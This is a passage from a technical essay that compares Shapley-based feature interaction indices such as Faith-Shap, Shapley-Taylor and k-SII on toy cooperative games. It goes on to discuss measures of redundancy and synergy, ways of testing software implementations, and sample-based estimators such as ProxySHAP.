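The numbers 1 and −p are the coefficients of the quadratic formula that generates every payoff except a lone person's. By definition, Faith-Shap and Faith-Banzhaf at maximum order 2 are the coefficients of the best-fitting quadratic formula. Indices that fit quadratic formulas therefore have a large advantage when a game is built from a quadratic formula, 11 payoffs are altered, and the expected answer is the original coefficients.

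Despite its advantage, Faith-Shap fails with five people instead of 11, giving each pair a score of zero. Even with 11 people, its fitted scores have a weighted squared error 4.5% lower than that of the generating formula, so the expected scores are not quite the best by Faith-Shap's own criterion. Still, the test measures how well an index ignores an exception to a quadratic rule, so an index not designed to recover such a rule can fail without being faulty.

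Matching the target is also weak evidence in favor of an index. Consider one invented for the purpose:

- The score of a pair is its pair effect when everyone else is present.
- The score of a person is their Shapley value minus half the sum of their pair scores.

This index satisfies linearity, symmetry, dummy and efficiency. At p = 0.1, it gives each pair 5.5 − 5.5 − 5.5 + 5.4 = −0.1 and each person 0.5 + 5 × 0.1 = 1. At p = 0.2, it gives each pair −0.2 and each person 1. It matches the target exactly both times, which Faith-Shap does not. But hardly anyone would recommend it, because it scores each pair from a single context. A special rule about teams of nine or ten would distort its scores as badly as the rule about working alone distorts Shapley-Taylor's.

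### Prediction as a separate aim

A good reply to the charge of circularity is to drop the expected answers, 1 and −p, and measure how well the scores predict the payoffs, as Tsai and colleagues also do. The rules of the game fix the payoffs, so nobody has to decide in advance what a person's effect should be. The fitted indices do far better than k-SII and Shapley-Taylor by this measure too.

The aim also has a motivation independent of this game, since Tsai and colleagues present their indices as extending the best-fit property of the Shapley and Banzhaf values from single players to groups.

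When scores predict a game's values well, a user can estimate an output by addition instead of running the model again. Suppose the 11 players are warning signs in a fraud detector that behaves like the game at p = 0.1, and an investigator learns that three of the signs were recording errors. The detector's output for the other eight is 5.2. Adding the Faith-Shap scores for those eight gives 5.09, while adding the Shapley-Taylor scores gives 2.8.

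This reply, however, replaces the claim that Faith-Shap finds each person's true effect with the weaker claim that its scores predict payoffs well. Faith-Shap is defined by minimizing prediction error, so its good predictions mostly confirm that the definition works. It is still unclear whether readers of an explanation want predictions, and for which coalitions. Fumagalli and colleagues showed that SII is also a best fit, so "best fit" does not identify a single index until someone has chosen the weights and the prediction rule.

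### The three-way cross

Other toy games lead to different verdicts. In the three-feature game of Dhamdhere and colleagues, each feature adds 1 and all three together add a further c. With c = 12, the expected scores are 1 for each feature and 4 for each pair, and the Shapley-Taylor index returns these scores. Faith-Shap gives each feature −1 and each pair 6. These match the k-SII scores, which Dhamdhere and colleagues had rejected because some were negative, so Faith-Shap fails by their standard.

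Faith-Shap predicts better than Shapley-Taylor here. The joint term is the same size as the one in the review "not very good" but has the opposite sign, so the squared errors again add up to 24 for Faith-Shap and 48 for Shapley-Taylor. The expected scores and the prediction test favored the same indices in the non-cooperation game but favor different ones here, so whether they agree depends on the game.

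### The majority game

Dhamdhere and colleagues also used a majority vote, in which a coalition earns 1 if it contains at least half of the players and 0 otherwise. With three players, any two are enough. The Shapley-Taylor index gives each player 0 and each pair 1/3. They conclude that a majority vote is entirely about interaction, which they call "intuitively reasonable". SII gives each pair 0, which they find unexpected, since two players are just enough to form a majority.

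SII is zero for the pair because it gives equal weight to two effects that cancel. The pair effect is 1 when the third player is absent, because the two players win together and neither wins alone. It is −1 when the third player is present, because either of the two would already be enough to win.

Faith-Shap and the Banzhaf indices also weight small and large contexts equally, so they too give each pair 0. Faith-Shap gives each player 1/3, so the best quadratic formula for the game has no pair term, even though the game is supposed to be about interaction. The pair scores are 0 in a majority vote with any odd number of players. In such a vote, a coalition wins exactly when the players outside it would lose, so a pair's effect when some of the other players are present is the opposite of its effect when only the rest of them are present. These effects cancel in any index that weights small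 and large contexts equally. Shapley-Taylor gives a positive score only because it gives more weight to small contexts.

Tsai and colleagues criticize Shapley-Taylor for this same preference in the non-cooperation game. In both games, two players together cross a threshold that neither can cross alone. Dhamdhere and colleagues want the pair score to reflect this, while Tsai and colleagues want it to exclude the threshold's effect.

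| Game | Expected scores | Shapley-Taylor (player, pair) | Faith-Shap (player, pair) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-way cross, c = 12 | 1 and 4 | 1 and 4 | −1 and 6 |
| Majority of three | pair score not zero | 0 and 1/3 | 1/3 and 0 |
| Non-cooperation, p = 0.1 | 1 and −0.1 | 0 and 0.1 | 0.955 and −0.091 |

In each row, the researchers who set the expected answer also proposed the index that gives it. This need not be bad faith, because people who propose an index usually have a clear idea of what it should do and choose examples that show it. But such examples are more useful for explaining an index than for ranking it against others.

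Dhamdhere and colleagues complain that SII gives the group of all three voters a score of −2, which they call a non-intuitive number. The Shapley-Taylor index also gives the group −2 when its maximum order is 3, because it then returns the Möbius coefficients.

### Joint Shapley values

A year later, Harris, Pymar and Rowat (2021) reused both games in *Joint Shapley Values*, describing them as models with known "ground truths". They fault the Shapley-Taylor index for giving single voters zero in the majority game, since a voter does contribute when joining one other voter. Dhamdhere and colleagues had counted that zero as a strength. Tsai and colleagues make essentially the same complaint as Harris and colleagues, but about the zero in the non-cooperation game.

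The joint Shapley value extends the idea of players arriving in random order by letting them arrive in groups. At each step, the next group is equally likely to be any group of the remaining players, up to the maximum size. A group's score is the amount it adds when it arrives together, averaged over all sequences, with zero for sequences in which its members arrive separately.

With three voters and groups of up to two, there are six possible first arrivals. A given pair arrives first with probability 1/6 and adds 1. It arrives just after the third voter with probability 1/6 × 1/3 = 1/18 and again adds 1, so its score is 1/6 + 1/18 = 2/9. A single voter adds something only by arriving second, after exactly one other voter. This can happen in two ways, each with probability 1/18, so the voter's score is 1/9. The scores of the three voters and three pairs sum to 1, the full payoff.

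These scores measure how much a group of features contributes as a block, not how much the features interact. In the three-feature game with c = 0, each feature adds 1 whatever else is present, so there is no interaction. The joint Shapley value still gives each pair 4/9 and each single feature 5/9, because two features that arrive together add 2. An interaction index that gave a pair 4/9 here would be wrong. Harris and colleagues describe their measure as complementary to the interaction indices.

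The difference shows up on real data too. Harris and colleagues trained a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) to predict house prices in Boston. The two most important features were the number of rooms and the share of lower-status residents. Among all single features and pairs, this pair had the third-largest joint Shapley value but only the 16th-largest Shapley-Taylor score. The rankings can differ this much because two features can both matter a great deal without having much effect on each other.

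In the non-cooperation game at p = 0.1, the same arrival process gives each person about 0.06 and each pair about 0.09. At p = 0.2, it gives about −0.11 and 0.02. The pair scores are positive even though every pair quarrels, because two people who arrive together usually add more work than their quarrels remove. These scores correctly answer the question that Harris and colleagues ask, but they would be judged badly wrong if the expected answer were 1 for each person and −p for each pair.

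### The wind-turbine game

The wind-turbine game of Tsai and colleagues is harder to criticize as circular. Its payoffs contain a logarithm, so no quadratic formula generates them and there are no coefficients to recover. The only expectation is that pair scores will be positive, because falling costs make returns rise.

With the cost given in the story, the payoffs are:

| Members | Payoff | Added by the last to join |
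|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 1.80 | −1.20 |
| 3 | 3.23 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 4.78 | 1.55 |
| 5 | 6.42 | 1.64 |
| 10 | 15.20 | 1.81 |
| 11 | 17.03 | 1.83 |

Returns rise only from the second member on. A lone member, who pays nothing, earns 3, while two members together earn less. The pair effect is positive in 511 of 512 contexts. The exception is when nobody else has joined, where it is −4.20, the largest effect in magnitude. It is 2.62 when one other person has joined and between 0.02 and 0.13 when two or more have.

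| Index | Member | Pair |
|---|---|---|
| Faith-Shap | 1.20 | 0.07 |
| Faith-Banzhaf | 1.19 | 0.09 |
| Banzhaf interaction | 1.65 | 0.09 |
| SII | 1.55 | −0.12 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 3 | −0.29 |

The SII score can be checked by subtracting the first arrival's contribution from the last arrival's and dividing by 10, which gives (1.83 − 3)/10 = −0.12. For Shapley-Taylor, the 11 single scores of 3 add up to 33, but the full family earns only 17.03. The 55 pair scores must therefore add up to 17.03 − 33 = −15.97, or −0.29 each.

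The sign error in the printed payoff formula did not affect these scores. Taken literally, the formula would give each member a Shapley value of 2.45, but the published value is 1.55, which matches 17.03/11. The text also states that only the two Banzhaf-based indices capture the positive interaction, although the published table gives Faith-Shap 0.07. This statement is probably a mistake, because the next paragraph treats the 0.07 as a sign that members cooperate. It is more misleading than the sign error, since someone who read only that sentence would conclude that Faith-Shap had failed its own authors' test.

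The family in the story already owns one turbine, so two members should need to build only one more, but the payoff formula subtracts the cost of two. If each team built one turbine fewer than it has members, the payoffs would start at 3, 3.61 and 4.80. The pair scores would then be 0.01 for Faith-Shap, 0.09 for the Banzhaf indices, −0.12 for SII and −0.27 for Shapley-Taylor.

The signs stay the same in this version, but the expectation becomes less convincing. Each member wants the free turbine and only one can have it, so the negative pair effect in the empty context is a real conflict of interest between two people rather than an accounting error. Whether a pair score should reflect that conflict or the falling cost of construction depends on what the family wants to know. For example, the conflict matters to two members deciding whether to start a business together, while the falling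 cost matters to a family of eight deciding whether to admit a ninth.

### Choosing an index for a purpose

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn treat each method as a policy for distributing the joint effects of groups, which helps explain why these disputes keep coming up. Shapley-Taylor, k-SII and Faith-Shap differ only in how they distribute the effects of groups too large to have their own score.

The disputed parts of the toy games are all of this kind. At maximum order 2, the cross has a joint effect of 12 among three features, and the majority game has a joint effect of −2 among three voters. In the non-cooperation game, the threshold creates joint effects for every group of three or more people. The games' payoffs do not determine how to assign these effects.

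Lundstrom and Razaviyayn suggest choosing a method to fit the purpose. Shapley-Taylor assigns all effects of groups above the maximum scored size to groups of that size, which may suit someone searching for strong interactions of exactly that size. A method that also spreads these effects over smaller groups may suit someone interested in every size up to the maximum. They think a single best method is unlikely to exist, because different combinations of reasonable axioms each lead to a different unique method.

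Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give a toy example that shows how much the expected answer can depend on facts outside the game. A model multiplies the hundredth power of one feature by a second feature. Both features equal 2, and a missing feature counts as 0, so the output is 2^101 when both are present and 0 otherwise. The Shapley value divides the output equally, which they find intuitively wrong given the model's formula. They prefer integrated gradients, which adds up the model's slopes along a straight line from the missing values to the actual ones and gives the first feature 100/101 of the output.

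But removing either feature reduces the output to zero, so the two are interchangeable in the coalition game, and the equal split is a reasonable answer to a question about removing features. They differ only in how the output responds to gradual changes, so the unequal split is reasonable if the question is about changing them slightly.

*The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli, 2026) makes the choice of question explicit by measuring how much one feature influences another feature's attribution. The method keeps the second feature present, treats its attribution as the payoff of a new game among the remaining features, and calculates the first feature's Shapley value in that game. This value, called a meta-attribution, is directional, so the influence of "not" on the score of "good" can differ from that of "good" on the score of "not".

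If the original attributions are Shapley values, a feature's own effect is the payoff of that feature alone, and the meta-attributions in the two directions add up to the Shapley-Taylor pair score. In the non-cooperation game at p = 0.1, each person therefore has an own effect of 0, and each of the ten colleagues raises that person's attribution by 0.05, which gives the Shapley value of 0.5. Tsai and colleagues reject this zero, but it is what Baniecki and colleagues call the pure individual effect, which they want a method to isolate.

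Their own small test is a model with two features that outputs x₁ + x₁x₂². They expect a method to credit x₁ to the first feature alone and to keep the joint term, x₁x₂², separate. Recursive Shapley fails because it moves part of the joint term into the features' own effects. Shapley-Taylor, k-SII and Faith-Shap pass, since a model with two features has no groups larger than a pair whose effects need sharing. The test reveals a real fault, but it is no help in choosing among the indices that disagree about the non-cooperation game.

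Baniecki and colleagues describe their analysis of language models as a qualitative showcase of a few prompts. They add that a rigorous comparison of methods would also need measurements of faithfulness, such as tracking a model's output while inserting or deleting pairs of words. For these measurements, nobody has to specify the correct score for a pair beforehand, but someone still has to choose which words to remove and in what order.

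## What a negative pair score can mean

In the story behind the non-cooperation game, each pair lowers the payoff because two people get in each other's way, but the same numbers can arise when people only duplicate each other's work. For example, a job might consist of 55 small tasks worth 0.1 each, one for every pair of people, where either member of a pair can do that pair's task. Each person can then do ten tasks, worth 1 in total. Two people have one task in common, so together they earn 1.9, and all 11 earn 5.5. Any team S earns |S| minus 0.1 for each pair in it, which is exactly the quadratic part of the game at p = 0.1.

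If a person working alone still earns nothing, the two stories give the same payoffs for every team, so no method that uses only payoffs could tell them apart. The second story fails at p = 0.2 because teams of more than six then earn less as they grow, and duplicated work cannot make a team worse off.

### Substitution, conflict and gating

At least three different mechanisms can make a pair score negative. Suppose a fraud detector's output starts at 0 and depends on two warning signs:

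- Substitution: either sign is enough. Each raises the output to 1 by itself, and both together also give 1.
- Conflict: the signs cancel. A new phone and a new address each raise the output to 0.5, but together they suggest that the customer has moved, and the output returns to 0.
- Gating: one sign switches the other off. A payment from abroad raises the output to 1. A travel notice has no effect by itself, but when it is on file the foreign payment no longer counts.

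| Mechanism | First sign alone | Second sign alone | Both | Pair effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Conflict | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| Gating | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

With two features there is only one context, so every index in the original comparison gives the pair −1 in all three cases. But the effect of removing a sign differs between cases. If the first sign turns out to be a recording error, removing it changes nothing under substitution or gating, but raises the output by 0.5 under conflict. Removing the second sign raises the output by 1 under gating.

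The payoffs of the single signs distinguish the three cases. An efficient index of maximum order 2 gives these payoffs here, and together with the pair score they determine the whole game. The ambiguity is therefore a problem for people who read pair scores without these payoffs, for example in a ranked list of interactions. People often call every negative pair score "redundancy", which is correct only for substitution.

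### One score for an OR and an AND

*How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) gives an example in which random values replace the missing features. Two inputs are uniform between 0 and 1 and count as active above 0.5. An OR outputs 1 if at least one input is active, and an AND outputs 1 only if both are. The first two rows below are Oh's, and the third follows from the same calculation.

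| Function and input | Neither known | First known | Second known | Both known | Pair effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR, both active | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.25 |
| AND, only the first active | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |
| OR, both inactive | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.25 |

The first row is substitution and the second is gating. In the third row, the inputs reinforce each other. Learning that one is inactive lowers the output by 0.25, and learning that the other is too lowers it by a further 0.5. This is synergy, but the score is negative because the inputs push the output down. Conversely, an AND with both inputs inactive has a pair effect of +0.25, although either inactive input is enough to make the output 0. A reader therefore has to know whether the features raise or lower the output before interpreting the sign.

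The sign also depends on which feature values are typical in the data. Oh points out that a term c × x₁ × x₂ contributes an expected interaction of c × (x₁ − its mean) × (x₂ − its mean), at least when the inputs are independent. Even if c is positive, this is negative when one feature is above its mean and the other is below.

Oh found a similar pattern in a random forest that predicts medical insurance charges. The interaction between smoking and their other features averaged $7,198 for smokers with a body-mass index of 30 or more and −$8,804 for smokers below 30. The model predicts much higher charges for people who both smoke and are obese. The average over all customers includes this increase but the predictions for thinner smokers do not, so their score is negative even though a low body-mass index does not conflict with smoking.

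### Labels for how a feature acts

Oh proposes adding a label to each feature of a prediction. The label depends on three quantities, each averaged over background data:

- the standalone effect, which is the change when the feature joins the empty coalition
- the in-context effect, which is the change when it joins all the other features
- the effect of the remaining features without it.

A feature is "inactive" if its standalone and in-context effects are both negligible, "standalone" if they are about equal, "reversed" if they have opposite signs, and "amplified" if the in-context effect is larger. If the in-context effect is smaller, the feature is "redundant" when the remaining features reproduce at least half of the lost effect, and "gated" otherwise.

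In both the OR and the AND of Oh's example, the first input has a standalone effect of 0.25 and an in-context effect of 0. The remaining input raises the output by 0.25 in the OR, so the label is "redundant", and lowers it by 0.25 in the AND, so the label is "gated".

Oh tested the labels on random forests, boosted trees and neural networks trained on functions with known mechanisms. Oh determined the correct label from the function and the input, not from the labelling rules. For instance, the first input of an AND should be labelled amplified when both inputs are active and gated when only the first is. The test used 15 inputs for each case and three random seeds.

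| Information used | Overall accuracy | Redundant cases | Gated cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| The feature's own k-SII score and its pair score | 0.49–0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Oh's three quantities | 0.86–0.88 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Oh's rules applied to k-SII scores | 0.88–0.91 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| k-SII scores plus the sign of the partner's score | 0.91–0.94 | 0.99 | 0.75 |

The zeros in the first row overstate the baseline's weakness. Oh gave it no rule for separating redundant from gated features, so it had to fail on both. A baseline that always answered "redundant" would have got every redundant case right and every gated case wrong. But no rule could have done better than guess on the OR and the AND above, because the first input has a single score of 0.25 and a pair score of −0.25 in both.

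The last two rows matter more. Shapley interactions contain enough information to distinguish substitution from gating if one also looks at the other features' scores. Oh accepts this and presents the labels, rather than the new estimates, as the main contribution.

The labels have their own weakness, because they use only two contexts for each feature, the empty one and the full one. In the non-cooperation game at p = 0.1, a person adds nothing in either context, so every person would be labelled "inactive". The labels make more sense without the threshold. Each person would then be "redundant" at p = 0.1, where duplicated work explains the payoffs, and "reversed" at p = 0.2, where duplicated work cannot explain them.

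The results also depend on the smallest effect a user counts as relevant. When Oh set this threshold at 10% of the output's standard deviation, the labels on trained models matched those on the true functions about 95% of the time, compared with only 60% to 70% at a threshold of 1%. Oh did not test whether the labels help people understand a prediction.

### The three-way XOR

*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) argues that a single signed number is the wrong kind of output for a pair. Its main example is the XOR of three random bits, which is 1 if an odd number of the bits are 1. If any bit is missing, the output is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so every coalition without all three bits has a payoff of 1/2. The Möbius coefficients of single bits and pairs are therefore zero, and the coefficient of all three bits is 1/2 if the output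 is 1 and −1/2 if it is 0.

Their theorem shows that Shapley-Taylor, Faith-Shap and high-order k-SII give each pair a score of zero, which they argue erases the interaction. It also shows that SII and order-2 k-SII give each pair 1/4 or −1/4, which spreads a three-way effect over pairs.

The theorem specifies the order for k-SII but not for Shapley-Taylor or Faith-Shap, and the claim about those two holds only if the maximum order is at least 3. At maximum order 2, Faith-Shap adds half of a three-way coefficient to the score of each pair, and Shapley-Taylor adds a third of it.

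| Index | Pair score at maximum order 2 | Pair score at maximum order 3 |
|---|---|---|
| SII | ±1/4 | ±1/4 |
| k-SII | ±1/4 | 0 |
| Faith-Shap | ±1/4 | 0 |
| Shapley-Taylor | ±1/6 | 0 |

The proof assumes that a Shapley-Taylor or Faith-Shap pair score never depends on the coefficients of larger groups. The three-feature test of Dhamdhere and colleagues is a counterexample, since they designed their index to assign the three-way term to the pairs. At maximum order 3 the pair scores are zero, but the group of three then has its own score of ±1/2, which captures the three-way term.

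A weaker version of the argument still holds. At maximum order 2, a reader cannot tell from a pair score of −1/4 that the interaction needs a third bit. The minus sign only shows that the output is 0.

Aghilar and colleagues also report that their method recovers up to 411 times as much interaction as the standard indices do on a network trained to compute this XOR. This figure is hard to reconcile with the theorem, which gives a ratio of 2 (1/2 for their measure and 1/4 for the size of the SII score). SII scores of 1/4 and −1/4 nearly cancel when averaged over many inputs, so dividing by that average could produce a ratio in the hundreds.

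### Unique, redundant and synergistic parts

In place of a signed score, Aghilar and colleagues give each feature three numbers. They measure how much the feature reduces the model's prediction error when it joins each coalition, and then calculate:

- the unique part: the smallest reduction in any context
- the redundant part: the reduction in the empty context minus the smallest one
- the synergistic part: the largest reduction minus the one in the empty context.

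For each bit of the XOR, these are 0, 0 and 1/2, so all of its value is synergistic.

The method is less informative about negative interactions. With two features, each feature has two contexts, and its contributions in them differ by the pair effect. The redundant part is then the size of a negative pair effect, and the synergistic part is the size of a positive one. If the outputs in the fraud examples are reductions in error, the redundant part is 1 for both features under substitution, conflict and gating. Only the unique part adds information beyond the pair effect. It is 0 for both features under substitution and −0.5 for both under conflict. Under gating it is 0 for the foreign payment, as under substitution, and −1 for the travel notice.

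The experiments show a similar weakness. Aghilar and colleagues trained networks on eight features with known roles, including one redundant pair. Their estimates of uniqueness and pairwise synergy correlated well with the true roles (0.98 and 0.91), but their estimates of redundancy correlated poorly (0.19 for single features and 0.26 for pairs).

They also define a pair's synergy as its largest positive effect in any context, and its redundancy as its largest negative effect. This avoids cancellation between contexts, but a single unusual context can determine the result. In the non-cooperation game at p = 0.1, a pair would have a synergy of 1.9 and a redundancy of 1.1. Both values come from the threshold, and the ordinary loss of 0.1 would not appear.

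### The redundancy gap

Kim, Babiker and colleagues (2026) measure substitution directly in *Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers*. They study neural networks that combine two kinds of input, such as a film's poster and its plot summary, to find out when a word and an image patch can substitute for each other. They note that a negative SII is not enough to show this, because antagonism can also produce one.

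For each sampled context, they calculate how much the output rises when they add the first feature, the second feature, or both. Two quantities follow from these gains:

- the base, which is the smaller of the joint gain and the best single gain, or zero if that is negative
- the span, which is the distance between the joint gain and the best single gain.

The redundancy score, which the paper calls the redundancy gap, is the average base divided by (1 + the average span). It is high when the better feature alone achieves about as much as both together. The table below compares the measures on the fraud examples.

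| Measure | Substitution | Conflict | Gating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair score | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Oh's labels | both redundant | both reversed | payment gated, notice amplified |
| Redundant part of each sign (Aghilar and colleagues) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Redundancy gap | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The redundancy gap separates substitution from the other two mechanisms, which a signed score cannot do, but its formula would also count an irrelevant feature as a perfect backup. If one feature raises the output by 1 and the other has no effect, the best single gain and the joint gain are both 1, so the redundancy gap is also 1. Kim and colleagues intend that either feature alone should nearly suffice, but the formula uses only the larger of the two single gains.

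Kim and colleagues tested their rankings by deleting the top 5% of pairs from a pool of important features and comparing the results with those from deleting random pairs. Deleting the pairs with the highest redundancy gap lowered performance more than deleting random pairs on all three datasets. On the film data, for example, the F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy) fell from 0.679 to 0.593, compared with 0.614 for random pairs. They report that deleting pairs ranked by SII also lowered performance consistently more than deleting random ones, but on a hate-speech dataset the accuracy was slightly higher after deleting the SII pairs (0.6798) than after deleting random ones (0.6796).

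This test shows that the selected pairs matter, but not that their members are substitutes, because deleting both members of any important pair should do damage. If deleting either member alone did little damage and deleting both did a lot, that would be evidence of substitution.

### Redundancy in the data

Two features can also be redundant because they carry the same information in the data, even if the model simply adds them up. Suppose a model outputs x + y, where x and y are jointly normal with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.5. If y is missing, one can replace it with its expected value given x, which is 0.5x. When x = y = 1, each feature alone gives 1.5 and both together give 2, so the pair effect is 2 − 1.5 − 1.5 = −1. Replacing the missing feature with an independent random value would give a pair effect of zero.

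*InstaSHAP* separates this kind of redundancy from synergy using statistics over the whole dataset. With the conditional replacement just described, it calculates the variance of each pair's interaction term and that term's covariance with the model's output. A positive variance shows that there is an interaction. A positive covariance then indicates synergy, and a negative one redundancy.

For the model x + y, the interaction term is −0.5(x + y). It is negative for x = y = 1 and positive for x = y = −1, so its sign for a single prediction doesn't show which kind of interaction the pair has. The covariance is −1.5, which correctly indicates redundancy. But if a pair has both kinds of interaction, the covariance reflects only their net effect.

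This measure does not detect whether one input can substitute for another inside the model. When the inputs are independent, the covariance equals the variance and is never negative, so an OR of two independent inputs counts as synergistic even though either input alone can activate it. Oh's labels and the covariance can therefore differ on whether two features are redundant, and both can be correct.

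*MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026) addresses the related question of whether a feature still adds information once the others are available. It replaces the average in the Shapley value with a minimum, so a feature scores zero if it adds nothing in at least one context. The paper's example is a causal chain of three variables like the one Raskutti and colleagues describe. The Shapley values are 0.33, 0.83 and 1.83, but the minimum contributions are 0, 0 and 1, because only the third variable is needed once all three are known.

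The minimum identifies redundant features only if a feature that adds nothing in one context also adds nothing in any larger context that includes it, a condition Zheng and Raskutti call null monotonicity. XOR violates this condition because each bit is useless until the other two are known and essential after that, so its minimum of zero is misleading. The non-cooperation game violates it too, since at p = 0.1 the first person to arrive adds nothing and the second adds 1.9. The minimum of zero happens to be right there because the eleventh person also adds nothing, but at p = 0.05 the eleventh person would add 0.5 and the minimum would still be zero. The minimum also doesn't show which features can replace each other. Two exact copies of an important feature both score zero, but discarding both would lose the information.

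Shamail and McWhite (2025), in *A General Algorithm for Detecting Higher-Order Interactions via Random Sequential Additions*, add features to a model in random orders and record how much each one reduces the error. For each pair, they plot the two reductions against each other, with a separate point cloud for each order of arrival, which keeps the order information that an average would lose. Only the first feature added helps if the two are redundant, and only the second helps if they are synergistic. The "L-score" summarizes the shape of the clouds on a scale from −1 for perfect synergy to 1 for perfect redundancy. A negative L-score therefore indicates synergy, whereas a negative pair score usually indicates redundancy.

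In one of their synthetic tests, the outcome equals one feature, and a second feature is a noisy cube of the first. The L-score was strongly positive, while SHAP interaction values, a Shapley-based measure of pair effects, did not show the redundancy. The SHAP result is correct for a model that has learned to use only the first feature, because such a model has no interaction between the two. The L-score measures what each feature could contribute to prediction, so it is useful for choosing features but is of little help in explaining how a finished model treats a particular input.

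The L-score can also be ambiguous for groups of more than two features. When the outcome was the product of three features, each of the three pairs scored about −0.7. Shamail and McWhite count this as an advantage because the pair scores reveal the three-way interaction without extra terms. But three separate pairwise products could plausibly also give three negative scores, so the pattern alone does not show that all three features must be present.

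## From the toy game to software and trained models

To explain a real prediction, an analyst chooses a model output, decides how to fill in missing features, runs the model on some or all coalitions, uses a program to turn the payoffs into pair scores, and draws a conclusion. The non-cooperation game covers only part of this process.

| Step | In the non-cooperation game |
|---|---|
| Choose a model, an input and an output | There is no model |
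| Replace the missing features | The rules supply every payoff |
| Run the model on coalitions | All 2,048 payoffs are available |
| Calculate the scores | Tested, but only for identical players |
| Draw a conclusion | Compared with 1 and −p, or with the payoffs |

### Checking the code

The worked example in nshap is a good check of the calculation. Its printed scores all match the exact values to within 10^−12. The rounding errors matter only where the exact score is zero, because they can give it a sign. For example, the package prints the SII of a pair at p = 0.1 as about −6 × 10^−16 instead of 0. An automated test should therefore allow a small tolerance instead of checking signs.

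At maximum order 2, the example prints the scores of one person and one pair. The other 64 scores should repeat these two. Printing them all would not reveal whether a program had attached scores to the wrong features, because all 11 people in the non-cooperation game have the same score. Programs often store feature names as text, and text sorting puts "10" before "2", so a program that sorts the names at one stage and not at another will make this error.

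A small change to the game exposes such errors. Let person i contribute i units instead of 1. Number the 55 pairs from 1 to 55, and let pair k lose k/100. A person working alone loses one unit, as before. The threshold part of the game hasn't changed, so it has the same effect on every score as in the original game, and linearity gives the correct answers:

| Index | Person i | Pair k |
|---|---|---|
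| Shapley-Taylor | i − 1 | 0.2 − k/100 |
| k-SII | i − 0.5 | 0.1 − k/100 |
| Faith-Shap | i − 1/22 | 1/110 − k/100 |
| Faith-Banzhaf | i + 79/1,024 | −7/512 − k/100 |

All 11 people now have different scores, as do all 55 pairs, and swapping any two people or any two pairs produces an error of at least 0.01. In nshap, the data point can also hold the contributions 1 to 11, with the payoff function reading them from there. This tests whether the package passes the right data to the payoff function, which the original example cannot do because its payoff function ignores the data point.

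The original game has no one who never affects the payoff, so one can test the dummy axiom by adding a twelfth person who doesn't, even by counting toward the two people the task needs. The new person and their 11 pairs should all score zero, and the other 66 scores should stay the same.

Even this version would miss some errors, because the threshold affects a pair only when at most one other person is present. Code with wrong weights on larger contexts would still pass if the weights had the right total. Adding a bonus of 6 to the game whenever persons 2, 5 and 9 are all present would catch many of these errors. Faith-Shap and k-SII should then add 3 to each of the three pairs and subtract 1 from each of the three people. Shapley-Taylor should add 2 to each pair and leave the single scores unchanged.

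Thies and colleagues include a more general version of this idea in their tests. They draw Möbius coefficients at random, which gives asymmetric games with interactions of many sizes. The exact scores can be computed from the coefficients.

The shapiq library by Muschalik and colleagues is a second program useful for comparison. It lets users define their own games and calculates exact scores when the number of players is small. It comes with exact scores for 2,042 configurations of its benchmark games, many of them based on trained models. For games with up to 16 players, it stores the payoffs of all coalitions, up to 65,536 per game, so a programmer can test new code without running a model. If two packages agree, a programming slip is unlikely, but both could contain the same mistake, copied from a published formula.

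### Estimating scores from a sample

A film review of 30 words has over a billion coalitions, so a program runs the model on a sample of them to estimate the scores. In 2022, Tsai and colleagues reported 887 model evaluations for Faith-Shap on film reviews, against 2,781 and 3,960 for the alternatives. Fitting a formula makes good use of a small sample because each sampled payoff helps determine all the scores.

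These figures are now mainly of historical interest. In May 2026, Thies and colleagues introduced ProxySHAP, which estimates interactions in three steps:

- It runs the model on a sample of coalitions and trains a set of decision trees to predict the payoff from the list of features present.
- It calculates the interaction scores of the trees exactly.
- Optionally, it estimates the interaction scores of the trees' errors from the same sample and adds them.

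The last two steps rely on linearity, since the model's payoffs are the sum of the trees' predictions and their errors. The exact calculation is possible because each leaf of a tree applies to coalitions that contain certain features and lack others. For instance, a leaf might add 40 to every coalition that contains "good" but lacks "not". This is a small game with two non-zero Möbius coefficients, 40 for "good" and −40 for "not, good", so its scores are easy to calculate. The running time of ProxySPEX, the earlier tree-based method, can grow exponentially with tree depth, a problem that ProxySHAP avoids.

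The optional correction does not always help. For interactions among up to k features, the upper bound on its variance grows with n^(k−1) divided by the sample size, where n is the number of features. Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for games with fewer than 30 features, or for samples much larger than n^(k−1). Across 54 datasets, ProxySHAP had lower errors than its main competitors with both small and large samples, often by orders of magnitude. In one example, Thies and colleagues use 2,048 model calls to explain how an image-and-text model matches a picture to a caption, and the non-cooperation game has the same number of coalitions.

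In many of the tests on tabular data, the explained model was itself a set of decision trees, which may favor a method that uses trees. Thies and colleagues acknowledge this and report that the method's advantage also holds for other kinds of models. Their main measure is the distance between the estimated and exact scores of a given index, so a low error does not show that the index was a good choice.

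The non-cooperation game would be a misleading test of such estimators. Payoffs depend only on team size, so an estimator that used this fact would need just 12 evaluations. An estimator could also look good only because its sample missed the threshold. Suppose it draws 200 coalitions uniformly at random and fits a quadratic formula. With probability about one third, the sample contains nobody working alone. All the sampled payoffs then follow the quadratic rule, and the fit will normally return exactly 1 and −p. These are the scores that Tsai and colleagues expected, but they are not the true scores of any index they compared.

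Thies and colleagues usually give every coalition size the same chance of being drawn and never sample the same coalition twice. A sample of 200 would then normally contain most of the 11 one-person coalitions.

### Replacing the missing features

A trained model usually needs a value for every feature, so someone has to decide what it receives in place of the missing ones. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, compare several ways of doing this:

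- Baseline: a missing feature takes a fixed reference value.
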